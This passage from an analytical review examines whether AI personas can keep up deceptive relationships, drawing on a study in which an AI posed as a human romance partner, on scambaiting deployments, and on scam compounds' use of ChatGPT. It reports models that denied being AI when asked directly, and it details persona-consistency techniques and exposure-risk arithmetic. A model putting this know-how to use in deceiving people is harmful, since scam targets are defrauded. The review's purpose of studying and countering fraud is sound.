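Greenberg reports that only one of the 22 people (4.5%) concluded without help that a partner was an AI. With so few people, the true weekly rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 23%. If 4.5% of the remaining targets saw through their persona each week, about 45% would do so within 13 weeks. At a weekly rate of 0.1%, less than 2% would, and at 23%, about 97% would. The rate could also fall as targets grew attached to the persona, or rise as they accumulated evidence against it.

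### Twenty correct answers out of 22

After the week, the researchers told participants that one partner had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. If everyone had guessed at random, a result at least this good would happen about once in 16,500 attempts.

Gressel and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once it is known. On their account, participants had overlooked or explained away oddities, then reinterpreted them after learning that an AI was involved. Gressel told Greenberg that scam victims react the same way when they discover the truth.

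Hindsight bias can explain why the answer felt obvious to participants, but not why they chose correctly so often. They did not yet know which partner was the AI, so a general tendency to see signs of a machine in past messages could have led them to either one. Their accuracy required some real difference between the two. The researchers' account also assumes that there were oddities to reinterpret. It therefore seems more likely that the signs had been visible all along and that participants had no reason to look for them.

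Results from shorter tests suggest that a week of messages gives people a lot of evidence about whether they are talking to an AI. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes a Turing test in which a judge talks to a person and an AI at the same time, knows that one is an AI, and has five minutes to pick the human. Brunet's *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that judges in a three-party test picked GPT-4.5 as the human more than 70% of the time when it had a persona. Gressel and colleagues' participants faced the same choice and were right 91% of the time, even though they had not been looking for an AI during the conversations. The models and personas also differed, so the extra time may not explain all of the improvement. In *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, a small study discussed in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), judges chatted on WhatsApp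 for about seven minutes and identified the AI in nine of ten tests.

The question itself may have helped participants, because the researchers described the AI as "designed to build trust". That could have led participants to choose whichever partner had been more attentive. The researchers also asked them to explain their choice, but the paper doesn't summarise the answers, which might show whether participants relied on memory failures, style or just the hint. The doubts participants reported during the week were mostly about the AI's knowledge and kindness, so the high score doesn't show that they had noticed contradictions.

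A target in a real deception has a harder task than the participants, because nobody has told the target that one of two contacts is an AI. The participants knew this, so they began at even odds, and their twenty right answers to two wrong ones correspond to odds of ten to one. If a target initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a new contact is an AI, evidence of the same strength would raise that to only about 9%, which is easy to dismiss when the contact has become a friend.

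By the same arithmetic, if a warning from a bank, a relative or a news report raised the target's initial estimate to 30%, the same evidence would take it to about 81%. A handler with 50 personas could lose many of them after one well-publicised case, even if none made a new mistake. Warned targets would also accuse some real people. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people looked for AI participants in group chats. They identified about two-thirds of the AI participants, but half of their accusations were against humans.

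### Conditions that favoured the deception

The participants had good reason to trust their partners, because university researchers had told them that both were people. A stranger who messages a wrong number has no such backing. Participants also had to keep the study confidential until it ended, so they could not show the messages to a sceptical friend. The ban on photographs and calls also protected the personas. Participants were paid only after seven active days and a final survey, which gave a bored or suspicious person a reason to continue.

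Gressel and colleagues note that their participants were probably more used to digital technology than a typical scam victim, and so perhaps harder to deceive. They also note that, because daily contact was required, the study provides little evidence about the earliest stage of a scam, when many targets stop replying.

Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The researchers attribute this to lack of time or interest, not to anything harmful in the study. However, some may have lost interest because they found a partner dull or odd. If so, the results from the 22 who stayed would overstate how convincing the partners were.

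The human partners' inexperience weakens the claim that AI builds more trust than a professional scammer, though it doesn't affect whether the AI could keep its own story straight. According to Greenberg, the researchers describe the human partner as an expert in romance scams, but six hours of training provides much less experience than a scam worker gains in months. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better.

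The experiment was also an easy test of memory. The agent had six daily summaries to read by the last day, but would have about 90 after three months. It used only two personas, and each of its conversations was separate. Jairam presumably talked to all 14 women who finished, so he could have told two of them different things about his family, but the researchers don't report comparing the conversations. They kept the chat logs, so they could still look for contradictions, but they haven't released the logs.

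Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that a week is too short to show whether a model can keep a persona consistent for longer. They add that a real scam may not need this, because the AI can hand the target to a human specialist once it has established enough trust.

### Newer models and direct questions

The experiment took place in early 2025. Anthropic told Greenberg that the Claude model used is no longer available and that the results don't reflect its current safeguards. It said in its own evaluation, Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout 97% of the simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this test probably includes the request for money, which is much more conspicuous than the friendly conversation before it.

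A persona can also fail because the model admits to being an AI. In the original study, Gressel and colleagues asked three models five questions about being an AI, 20 times each, and no model ever admitted it. Greenberg reports that they later repeated the test with newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro still never admitted to being an AI. When asked a simple question, ChatGPT 5.5 admitted it in fewer than half of conversations and Claude Opus 5 never did, but both admitted it when the questioner objected that using AI to deceive people was unethical.

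Better models may therefore remember more and still be less dependable for a deceiver, because a single direct challenge could end the deception at once.

### Other studies that lasted more than a day

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment, or a longer study in which people privately message an AI they believe is human. The other studies that lasted several days lack either the deception or the private relationship.

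*LLMs Among Us* describes an experiment on a private copy of the social network Mastodon, with ten personas running on GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude. It had three four-day rounds, according to the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*. Participants knew that some accounts were bots, but they correctly identified other users as bots or people only 42% of the time, compared with 91% in Gressel and colleagues' study. Public political discussion probably reveals less about one account than a week of private chat does, and participants had to judge many accounts without knowing how many were bots.

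The longest covert experiment ran on Reddit from November 2024 to March 2025. Without the moderators' agreement, University of Zurich researchers used AI to write comments for dozens of accounts in r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, and The Decoder reports that they received 137 of the awards users give for changing their view. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that some accounts claimed false identities, such as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. According to iAfrica, the researchers wrote that no user had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

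Four months without exposure is weaker evidence for a handler than it sounds, because most of these comments were probably single contributions to separate discussions. An account could claim one identity on Monday and another on Friday, and only someone who read its history would notice. Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that people also reviewed the comments before posting them. They were checking for harmful content but could also have caught an obvious slip.

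In most studies of longer private conversations, people knew what they were talking to. In the trial reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. This shows that people will keep up daily contact for a month, but they have little reason to test the chatbot's life story, because it doesn't claim to have one. PsyPost reports on a study in which students exchanged about eight to ten messages a day for two weeks. Those who texted another student became less lonely, while those who texted an empathetic chatbot did not. An empathetic chatbot evidently doesn't always provide the benefits of human contact, although loneliness and trust are different outcomes.

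Brunet proposes a study that would come much closer to answering the question. Strangers, colleagues and close friends would talk to AI imitations of particular people for periods from ten minutes to six months. The researchers would weaken the imitation's memory or other components in some conversations and record how long each judge took to detect the imitation. Brunet also separates the number of messages from the time elapsed, because ten thousand messages in a week might expose contradictions, while ten messages over six months might expose a persona whose life never changes. In Gressel and colleagues' week-long experiment, a scripted illness and recovery were enough to make the persona's life seem to change.

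## AI personas deployed against real scammers

Scambaiting means posing as a victim to waste a scammer's time or collect evidence. Language models playing the victim have kept up conversations with real scammers, who had reason to doubt them, for much longer than the seven days of the blinded experiment.

These deployments come close to a direct test of an AI handler's consistency. The model has to make up details and keep them consistent for days or weeks, and a scammer who fails to spot a fake loses time and sometimes a bank account. But playing a victim is easier than being a handler, who has to steer the relationship. The victim can let the scammer choose the topics and mostly answer questions.

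### Seven weeks of CHATTERBOX

The best-documented system is CHATTERBOX, which Spokoyny and colleagues built at UC San Diego. Its 37 personas had accounts on Truth Social and Bluesky, waited for strangers to write to them, and could continue conversations on WhatsApp. Between 7 July and 25 August 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted them, and the researchers engaged 568 of these accounts.

Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44.3 messages and 7.8 days, with a median of about 26 messages. The longest ran to 487 messages over 46.3 days. The deployment lasted 49 days, so that conversation may have ended because the study did.

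Model usage for the whole system cost $72.61 in one month, or a little over $2 a day. Without the provider's discount for text it had already processed, the busiest period would have cost about $15 a day. These figures don't include the phones or the people who supervised the conversations.

### Good morning in the evening

In early trials, the model made mistakes that the personas' fixed biographies could not prevent. It wished people good morning when it was evening where the persona lived. It talked about weekend plans midweek. After a gap of several days, it carried on as if no time had passed.

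A language model can only guess the time unless the software supplies it. Spokoyny and colleagues timestamped every message in the persona's local time and gave the model the current time before each reply. They also gave the personas regular working hours and mealtimes. The model could then apologise for a long silence, or give a sensible answer when a scammer asked what it was having for breakfast. The researchers say this improved its references to time, but they don't report how often it still got them wrong.

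The model also tried to send selfies on platforms where CHATTERBOX couldn't send pictures. Labelling each message with its platform fixed this.

The model sometimes made mistakes that would have given the persona away at once, such as writing the scammer's next message as well as its own, or adding a comment about whether its reply was appropriate. The researchers made the model put each reply into a fixed format with room for a single message, and the software had it try again if the result didn't fit. This checks only the form of a reply, so a persona with one son could still mention two.

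Early versions of the system used OpenAI models and Llama 3 70B, which often refused to play along or wrote long, unnatural replies, and some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. The deployed system used DeepSeek-V3 for the first half of the study and Kimi K2 for the second. One conversation lasted 46 of the study's 49 days, so at least one scammer must have kept writing to a persona after its underlying model was replaced. The researchers don't say whether the persona's voice changed.

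### Two personas called Alex

The 37 personas shared eight WhatsApp accounts, grouped by first name, so Alex Johnson and Alex Williams would both appear as "Alex" with the same phone number.

Two personas named Alex can share a WhatsApp account as long as they talk to different people, but scammers sometimes contacted several personas. If a scammer was already chatting with one Alex on WhatsApp and then asked the other to move there, both personas would have used the same chat, and the scammer would have seen one contact with two different surnames, jobs and families.

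The software prevented this by stopping the second conversation when the scammer asked to move, which meant abandoning a conversation that was going well. Spokoyny and colleagues don't report any case in which two personas collided. Separate memories would not have solved the problem, because the scammer could still see both personas' facts on the same phone.

Sharing an account also meant that if a persona gave out the account's number, the software might be unable to match a new message to the right Alex. The personas therefore asked for the scammer's number and sent the first message.

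### How scammers check

In most conversations, scammers asked questions to test whether the persona was real. Some questions were direct, such as "are you a real person?", and others were about what the persona was doing at that moment. Scammers asked for a selfie in 20% of conversations, and CHATTERBOX sent one in 9%, from a set of matching AI-generated photos. A few scammers used "alaye", a codeword by which Nigerian scammers recognise each other. The persona replied that it didn't know the word, as a real victim probably would.

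These checks mostly test whether someone is there and looks right. They are much less demanding than PICon's 50 linked questions, and Spokoyny and colleagues describe no scammer who rechecked a persona's life story for contradictions.

Scammers also have reasons to overlook contradictions in a persona's story. A real victim may be worth thousands of dollars, while a few more messages to a fake one take little effort. Someone who forgets what they said last week may even seem a promising victim. Many of the people sending the messages are themselves trafficking victims and may have little reason to care whether a particular contact is genuine.

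Scam operations don't always keep good records. *Anansi* (Pitumpe and Rahmati, 2026) describes a system that replied to messages that scammers had sent to other people. The scammers engaged with it, apparently without checking whether they had ever contacted its number. Scammers who don't know whom they have messaged are unlikely to remember the personal details a persona gave them.

### The human share

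People did much of the work in CHATTERBOX. They decided which new contacts to engage, chose the opening line from a short list, and had to approve the first ten exchanges with each scammer. After that, the system could reply by itself, but a person had to check the conversation after every ten more messages from the scammer. A person also had to confirm each selfie and each move to another platform. At any point, reviewers could ask for new drafts, edit a draft, or write their own reply.

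Scammers wrote about two-thirds of the messages, so in a conversation of 26 messages the persona wrote about nine. If an exchange means one reply from the persona, people approved every reply the persona sent in a typical conversation. In a conversation of average length, the persona wrote only about five replies after the first ten. The longest conversation is better evidence of what the model could do alone, although people would still have checked it about 30 times.

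Reviewers could see the full history, so they could have caught a contradiction before the scammer saw it. Spokoyny and colleagues don't report how often reviewers changed a reply, or why.

### Too few chances to fail

Spokoyny and colleagues also do not report how often the personas contradicted themselves. The conversations lasted a long time, but they contained too little text to show that contradictions were rare.

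If a persona restates an old fact about once in 18 messages, as in the earlier example, the 10,480 messages that CHATTERBOX's personas sent would include about 580 restatements. An error rate of 1% would produce about six contradictions in the entire deployment. If 2% of contradictions lead to exposure, the chance that at least one scammer would see through a persona because of a contradiction is about 11%.

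At the same error rate, a handler with 50 personas would have a 63% chance of at least one exposure in three months. CHATTERBOX could therefore have run for seven weeks without trouble and still have been too unreliable for that handler. Scammers may ask about a persona's life more often than this calculation assumes, especially at the start, which would make the deployment a harder test. But a scammer who notices a contradiction may stop replying, and he would look the same in the data as one who had lost interest. The averages also exclude conversations of fewer than ten turns, where early suspicion would have its main effect.

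The researchers have the transcripts. Someone could list every claim that each persona made about itself and count the conflicts.

### Scambaiting by email and in job scams

*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated a ChatGPT-based system that exchanged emails with scammers to find out which bank accounts they used. The system ran for 154 days with ten identities, wrote to 2,638 addresses and got at least one reply from 1,285. Pitumpe and Rahmati's system, also called Anansi, dealt with job scams, in which a fake recruiter offers easy online work and later demands a deposit. It contacted 7,028 numbers over ten months and got replies from 1,901.

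| | CHATTERBOX | Email system | Anansi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of deployment | 7 weeks | 5 months | 10 months |
| Scammers engaged | 568 | 1,285 | 1,901 |
| Average conversation | 44 messages, 7.8 days | 13 messages, 10.6 days | Not reported |
| Longest conversation | 487 messages, 46 days | 20 messages, 139 days | Not reported |
| Human role | Approved early replies, then checked regularly | Reviewed every message, and edited some for 34 days | Stepped in when replies looked artificial |

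The averages aren't fully comparable, because CHATTERBOX's exclude the shortest conversations and the email system's include anyone who replied once.

The email study is the only one of the three that measured human editing. For 120 days, people read each message before it went out but did not change it. For another 34 days they could edit, and they sent 1,905 of 2,760 drafts (69%) unchanged. This figure is unreliable, because the paper also reports that 35.5% of all drafts had edits of five characters or fewer, and the two percentages add up to more than 100. It also doesn't show how many edits corrected contradictions rather than clumsy phrasing.

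Scammers revealed account details about as often with human editing as without it (34% of conversations against 31%, counting only scammers who replied). Siadati and colleagues argue that human help made the system more efficient, because the edited conversations were less than half as long on average (5.2 days against 12.9). But the period with editing was much shorter, which left less time for long conversations to develop. The system's instructions also changed during the study, so it wasn't a controlled comparison.

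Half of the scammers who gave account details did so within 3.3 days, typically after about eight messages. A persona could therefore obtain these details without being able to stay consistent for months.

The email personas also repeated nearly the same request for bank details in many messages across different conversations. Siadati and colleagues warn that scammers could learn to recognise such phrases. Each of the ten identities wrote to an average of about 260 addresses, so a scam group that pooled its emails might have linked several identities to one system. The study doesn't report whether any group did, or whether an identity told different scammers different things.

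Anansi stored one profile for each conversation, with details such as name, date of birth, job and employer. The profile stayed the same when the scammer changed platform or passed the persona to a colleague. These handoffs are a useful test of consistency, because a recruiter, a trainer and a customer-service agent might all ask the same questions and compare the answers. But job scammers follow scripts and are less interested in a victim's private life than romance scammers are.

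Anansi's conversations were also short. It collected 29,209 messages, an average of at most about 15 for each scammer who answered. It obtained cryptocurrency addresses in 521 interactions. Pitumpe and Rahmati stopped writing once they had an address, and 89% of the scammers gave up within a day. Most evidently had little invested in any one victim. Pitumpe and Rahmati don't report how often people had to take over or how often a persona contradicted itself.

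### When a scammer should walk away

A scammer who suspects a fake has to weigh wasted effort against the loss of a real victim. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, turned this choice into a mathematical model. After each exchange, the scammer sees a sign that is reassuring, ambiguous or suspicious, and updates his belief that he is talking to a real victim:

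new *p* = *Vp* / [*Vp* + *B*(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the scammer's belief, before the exchange, that the victim is real, *V* is the probability that a real victim would give that sign, and *B* is the probability that a scambaiter would. Suppose an AI persona is three times as likely as a person to say "good morning" in the evening. If 5% of a scammer's contacts are scambaiters, this slip lowers his belief that the victim is real from 95% to 86%, and he will probably carry on. If 30% are scambaiters, his belief falls from 70% to 44%.

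The same evidence damages a persona's credibility more when the scammer is already suspicious, as it does with targets who have been warned about AI. In the simulations, scammers abandoned under 1% of conversations when scambaiters made up 5% of their contacts, and 78% when scambaiters made up 80%. Scamming became unprofitable when scambaiters made up somewhere between 55% and 60% of contacts.

Satyam and colleagues also varied how well scammers could recognise a scambaiter and how well scambaiters could imitate a victim. Under the starting assumptions, scambaiters obtained account details in 23% of conversations. A modest improvement in scammers' detection cut this to about 10%, while much better imitation raised it to 52%. When both improved, scambaiters usually gained more than scammers did, because better imitation left fewer signs to detect.

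These percentages depend on values the researchers chose. They adjusted two of the scammer's costs to fit results from the email system and assumed most of the rest. The model also leaves out memory. A persona in the simulation is no more likely to make a mistake in its twentieth message than in its second, and no conversation lasts more than 25 turns. The model helps explain why scammers might tolerate mistakes, but it can't show whether mistakes build up over months.

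In the model, losing a persona does little harm. Each simulated campaign began with 1,000 email identities for the scambaiters and 50 bank accounts for the scammers, and in every test of larger operations, the bank accounts ran out first. A scambaiter can replace an exposed identity the same day, so researchers have little reason to aim for near-perfect consistency. A handler has more reason to, because losing a target after three months of daily conversation wastes all that work.

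### The longest conversations

Conversations with AI scambaiters have become longer. In *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud* (2022), small text-generating models confused or deceived several scammers, but most conversations ended within five rounds. In *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT*, Bajaj and Edwards (2023) ran a month-long trial with more than 250 fraudsters, and ChatGPT kept them talking longer than the control system did. In *Honeypot LLM Creation of the Scam Conversation Corpus*, Eder (2025) had GPT-4o play a victim who could move between Instagram, Telegram and email mid-conversation.

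The email system's longest conversation lasted 139 days, more than any other in these studies, but had only 20 messages. At the system's average message length, that is roughly 2,000 tokens, or two days of chat at the pace assumed earlier. The email system's busiest conversation had 206 messages over 56 days, or about 20,000 tokens. CHATTERBOX's 487 messages would total about 12,000 tokens if they averaged 25 tokens each. All of these fit easily in a single context window, so none of them tested whether a memory scaffold could keep a persona's story consistent.

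No published deployment seems to include three months of daily conversation between an AI persona and one target. *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud* reports that human scambaiters have kept exchanges going for months, so some scammers will stay that long. The human scambaiters interviewed for *Beyond the Prank* (2026) use language models mainly as helpers, for example to develop a persona. One interviewee warned that scammers can "catch on very quickly" to predictable automation.

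BeeSafe AI, a company that Spokoyny and Vogler founded with Ariana Mirian, may be the most likely source of a longer case. SC World's *Talk to the LLM* reports on Mirian's August 2026 talk about more than 1,000 conversations with scammers. They lasted seven or eight days on average, about as long as CHATTERBOX's a year earlier, and the two sets may overlap. The system still had a review every ten steps. BeeSafe AI claims to have collected tens of thousands of conversations in all, but it doesn't give their durations.

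## What scam operations use AI for, and what people still do

Romance-baiting operations already do much of what an AI handler would have to do. They maintain false identities with large numbers of people, mostly in writing, for weeks or months. If a model could do this alone, criminals would have an obvious motive to let it. How they use AI is therefore useful evidence of what models can do, although they may keep using human workers for reasons unrelated to the models' abilities.

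### Who remembers what

Gressel and colleagues divide these scams into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook stage, workers send opening messages to many strangers and drop anyone who has little money, rarely replies or keeps expressing doubts. In the Line stage, they befriend or court the remaining targets through frequent messages. In the Sinker stage, senior staff steer the target to a fake investment site that displays invented profits. The target can often withdraw a small sum at first, but later withdrawals run into fees, frozen accounts and supposed system errors.

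No single person has to remember the whole relationship, because scripts and records hold much of it.

| Stage | What the persona needs | Where it comes from | Reported uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | An opening line, and the target's age, job, family and finances | Scripts, and the worker's questions | Translation, varied greetings |
| Line | A backstory, and what each side has said | Persona profile, scripts, chat log, the worker's memory | Translation, polishing, drafting replies |
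| Sinker | The relationship so far, and the target's payments | Chat log, what the worker passes on, the fake investment site | Translation, some drafting |

Once workers have won a target's trust, they have to hand the target over to a different person, who writes as the same persona and has to learn weeks of conversation from the log. More than one operator may work on a target during the Line stage, and a stand-in may appear briefly on a video call. So the fair comparison for an AI handler is a team working from notes, which already makes money despite changing writers halfway through.

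One person running several personas isn't new either. Ko Oo, a scam worker in Yangon, posed as "Sophia", "Emily" and "May" to different men, according to The Irrawaddy's *Scam Operations Flourish in Myanmar’s Biggest City*. He passed the contacts he collected to senior colleagues, so he didn't need to keep the three personas' stories consistent for long.

### What insiders said about AI

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, made up 115 of them, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also worked out the structure of one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, using floor plans that survivors sketched and staffing figures that personnel staff confirmed. About 260 of the division's staff (87%) worked on Hook and Line. The rest handled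 the Sinker stage, management, money laundering and technology.

The researchers conclude that AI could readily take over the work of the 87%. The staffing figure alone doesn't show this, because it measures how many people do the talking, and a model might do that work well for a day without being able to keep it up for three months.

From mid-2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all 34 said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers routinely used it to rewrite rough drafts in a certain tone, such as that of an upper-class professional, and to translate messages into and out of languages they didn't speak. They also routinely pasted in part or all of a conversation and asked for a reply.

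In the last of these uses, a worker who pastes in only the latest messages has to catch any contradiction with earlier ones without the model's help. If the worker pastes in the full dialogue, the model is in the same position as in the full-history tests, and the worker is an extra check. Gressel and colleagues report both habits but not how common each was.

Fewer than 35% of the insiders described more ambitious uses, such as having a model write many different greetings. In a few trials, one worker used models to answer several targets at once. This is the closest thing in the interviews to an AI handler, but a worker was still in charge of the conversations.

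None of the insiders reported an operation that had fully automated the Line stage or an entire scam. The researchers did see growing automation of the Hook stage and the early part of Line over the previous year. In every account, senior specialists still handled the Sinker stage, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the percentages describe these 34 people and not the whole industry. A low-level worker may also know little about what a syndicate's software team is testing. Another worker's account supports the general picture. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent four months in the KK Park compound in Myanmar, described how ChatGPT was used there.

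### A hundred conversations a shift

*Four days to make victims fall in love*, an Associated Press investigation published in June 2026, gives the most detailed account of one worker's job. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from southern India, answered an advertisement for tourism work in Thailand, and armed men took him to a compound in Myanmar. There he posed as Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. He said that on a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles, and that he had four days to make each person fall in love.

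At that pace, a 12-hour shift would leave about seven minutes for each person. According to records Koorimannil smuggled out, he targeted about 50,000 people in a month, or almost 1,700 a day. Most of them could have received little more than an opening message. His work shows how many people a scammer can target with this software, but it is poor evidence about long relationships.

His job was to copy and paste replies from scripts that his bosses had generated. "Everyone is a robot there," he told the Associated Press. Neither he nor a model fully sustained the Ella persona, since his bosses prepared her words and he put them into the right chats. A tired worker who pasted a reply into the wrong window would leak one persona into another's chat. The article doesn't report how often he did this.

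Koorimannil used a program called KT, which reporters identified from a screenshot he took. Michael Di Girolamo of C4ADS, a non-profit research group working with the Associated Press, examined KT and a rival set of tools called 007TG. KT let a worker write to targets on 14 platforms and translated the messages (Di Girolamo, 2026, *Deceptive by Design*). It also recorded the chats, which supervisors could read in Chinese.

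KT also had a role-play chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A worker could give it information about a profession, and it would store this and suggest suitable replies in later conversations, so someone with little schooling could pose as an engineer. But Di Girolamo doesn't describe any feature that recorded what the persona had told each target about itself. Someone, or some other software, would have had to find those statements in the chat log.

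Scammers in the Philippines used the 007TG tools, which kept better track of targets. One of them, SCRM Champion, combined messages from 15 platforms, suggested follow-ups and could reply automatically. A 2024 job advertisement for an engineer to build it specified a system that would show whether anyone else in the network had already talked to a target. Workers could also pass targets to one another. Such a system would stop two workers from approaching the same person with different stories, but it wouldn't keep each worker's own story consistent.

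Automatic replies are the strongest sign that a model sometimes wrote a persona's messages without a person choosing the words, but Di Girolamo could not establish how long any operation left them switched on. SCRM Champion's code was encrypted, and some of what is known about it comes from marketing and the job advertisement. He could examine only the part of KT that runs on the user's computer. The 007TG business closed in December 2025 and blamed hackers.

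### What OpenAI saw in the accounts it banned

An AI company can see what scammers ask its models to do, which workers and reporters mostly can't. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group of accounts that seemed to be in Cambodia. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to translate ongoing conversations. Sometimes they asked it for a reply in a certain voice, such as a flirty young woman's, and supplied the persona's name, education, job, location and hobbies. In these cases, a person kept the biography and gave it to the model when needed, whereas CHATTERBOX's software supplied it from fixed files.

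Many of these attempts failed. Some targets called the conversation a scam, and others told the operator to leave them alone. OpenAI doesn't say what made them suspicious, so it's unclear whether contradictions caused the failures. Other conversations included references to payments of thousands of dollars.

By October 2025, one Cambodian operation was giving the model more to do. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), the operators had ChatGPT write detailed biographies for invented investment experts and messages in their voices. They often pasted in what a target had written and asked the model to continue as the persona. The operators still decided what to show it, so they were still responsible for anything outside the pasted text. OpenAI said that most of the scams it disrupted used AI for simpler tasks, and that scammers were mostly fitting AI into their existing methods.

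A second operation ran WhatsApp groups in which about half a dozen accounts discussed investments, one posing as an expert and the rest as investors. The scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. This is an easy way to coordinate several personas, because they are unlikely to contradict each other when one writer prepares every part in advance. But the prepared conversation is not enough if the target writes privately to one of the investors, because that persona then needs a history of its own.

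OpenAI's most recent case is similar, although models had improved a great deal by then. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network, probably in or near the Cambodian city of Poipet, that ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams. Some users had ChatGPT write and translate messages for lengthy romantic conversations they held under false identities. OpenAI doesn't say how many days these conversations lasted, or whether the model could see the earlier messages. Users also kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, so the network still relied on a workforce. It may have contacted hundreds of targets, far fewer than Koorimannil did alone.

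Police and government accounts from 2026 agree that scam centres are using more AI, but they contain little about memory. In The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026), Neal Jetton, the head of Interpol's cybercrime directorate, stressed efficiency and mentioned voice cloning and quickly made profile pictures. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026) opens with a mother who was certain she had heard her daughter crying on the phone. This kind of cloned voice has to convince someone only once, for a few minutes, and there is no earlier conversation it could contradict.

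### When a platform closes the account

Account bans can interrupt a persona however well the model remembers earlier conversations. After WhatsApp banned the investment groups in the second Cambodian case, the operators generated messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them. OpenAI knows this because the scammers had unwittingly contacted one of its investigators, who received the excuse. A ban therefore adds another lie that the operation has to keep track of and tell consistently to all its targets.

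A ban can also cut off access to a persona's history if the only record was in the closed account. 007TG offered another tool for permanently transferring data from banned accounts, which suggests that its customers often had this problem. Interruptions can affect many accounts at once. Over four days in May 2026, an American government task force and several technology companies disrupted more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts, according to the Associated Press.

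When an AI company bans the operator, the persona can still reach its targets, but the operator can no longer use that company's model to write the messages. In a scam compound, the worker can go back to the script or paste the conversation into another model. An AI handler with no staff would need software that switches models automatically, and nobody would be there to notice if the personas' manner changed.

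### Ready-made tools and false employees

The strongest claims about automation come from HUMAN, a security firm that sells protection against it. For *FunFoneFarm and the Off-the-Shelf Scam Economy*, the firm's Elizen, Santos and Sell bought a "phone farm", a rack of phones that one person can control together, and looked at the products scammers can buy to go with it. They write that a single bot can hold hundreds of conversations at once, around the clock and in any language, so scams no longer need rooms full of people.

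The researchers' evidence supports a more modest claim. The AI built into the farm's control software helped users write automation scripts but did not run the farm. Sellers advertised other products that automate conversations on dating apps, but the researchers did not show how well these work over time. They also set up a few dating profiles and received messages for several days, many of which seemed automated. One exchange turned into an offer of online work, then stalled because the researcher hadn't named a payment service and the bot could not continue without one, which suggests that it was following a script.

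In Elizen and colleagues' list of costs, the version that takes the least effort to run comes to $2,970 a month, including $480 for human "chatters" and $500 for general AI use. They also found advertisements recruiting people to manage conversations with victims. They say the chatbots handle the early stages and weed out people who are unlikely to pay, which matches what insiders told Gressel and colleagues about the Hook stage.

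Fraudulent remote workers can keep up one false identity for months, as long as any in a romance-baiting scam. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used its model Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass technical tests and do the work once American technology companies hired them. Some seemed unable to write code or professional English without it. But a person still holds the job and has to remember what they have told their colleagues, while the model mainly supplies skills they lack. Colleagues ask mostly about the work, and a written CV covers much of the rest, so the worker has few personal stories to keep straight.

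### Why operations keep people

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. Whether labour is cheaper depends on the model. By the earlier estimate, rereading every full history for a handler's 50 targets would cost about $200 a month with GPT-4o-mini. A stronger model at 15 times the price would cost $3,000 a month, though using summaries would greatly reduce that.

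A cheap model would probably have cost less than a worker, and a strong one that reread everything would have cost more. One Myanmar company offered a scammer about 1.5 million kyats a month, or roughly $700 at The Irrawaddy's exchange rate. Syndicates pay trafficked workers much less, if anything, and charge them for amenities, but still have to house, feed and guard them.

The insiders' explanation is therefore partly about ability, because cost would have been a reason to automate if the cheapest models had been good enough to maintain 50 relationships. The insiders may have been thinking of the cost of better models, or of the engineers and supervisors an automated system would need. They may also have been wrong about the price.

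Caution also seems to matter, and not only in the Sinker stage. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared the Chinese government was watching. This ruled out the two models that CHATTERBOX ended up using in place of OpenAI's. Some operations may have kept using people because they had banned the more suitable models.

Syndicates also have less reason to automate when they already have workers. One that has a building, guards and hundreds of captive staff saves little by leaving them idle. Compounds were still very large in 2026. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (Wu, 2026) describes one of about 197 acres where 10,000 people had worked. A new group without a compound would have more reason to automate, and Gressel and colleagues expect police raids to push more operations towards automation.

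Gressel and colleagues report no failed trials of models, though some insiders would probably have described them if models couldn't do the work. Their own agent also won people's trust for a week without anyone writing its messages. Cheap labour and caution can explain most of what scammers do without assuming that models fail at the Line stage. But operations that always have a worker at the keyboard don't show whether a model could manage three months.

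### The operations nobody interviews

All of these sources are more likely to cover operations that employ people. OpenAI can describe only the accounts it catches, and the July 2026 investigation began with a tip from WhatsApp. Workers who paste hundreds of romantic messages into ChatGPT leave obvious evidence with OpenAI, while a group that ran a freely available model on its own computers would leave no evidence with any AI company.

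The interviews have the same problem, more severely. Gressel and colleagues depended on trafficking survivors and other insiders, and the Associated Press on leaked files and on workers like Koorimannil, who smuggled out his own records. A fully automated scam would have no captive workers to escape and describe it. None of the 34 insiders knew of one, which shows that full automation was not standard practice in the compounds they came from but is much weaker evidence about small groups elsewhere.

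## Networks of AI personas on dating apps and social media

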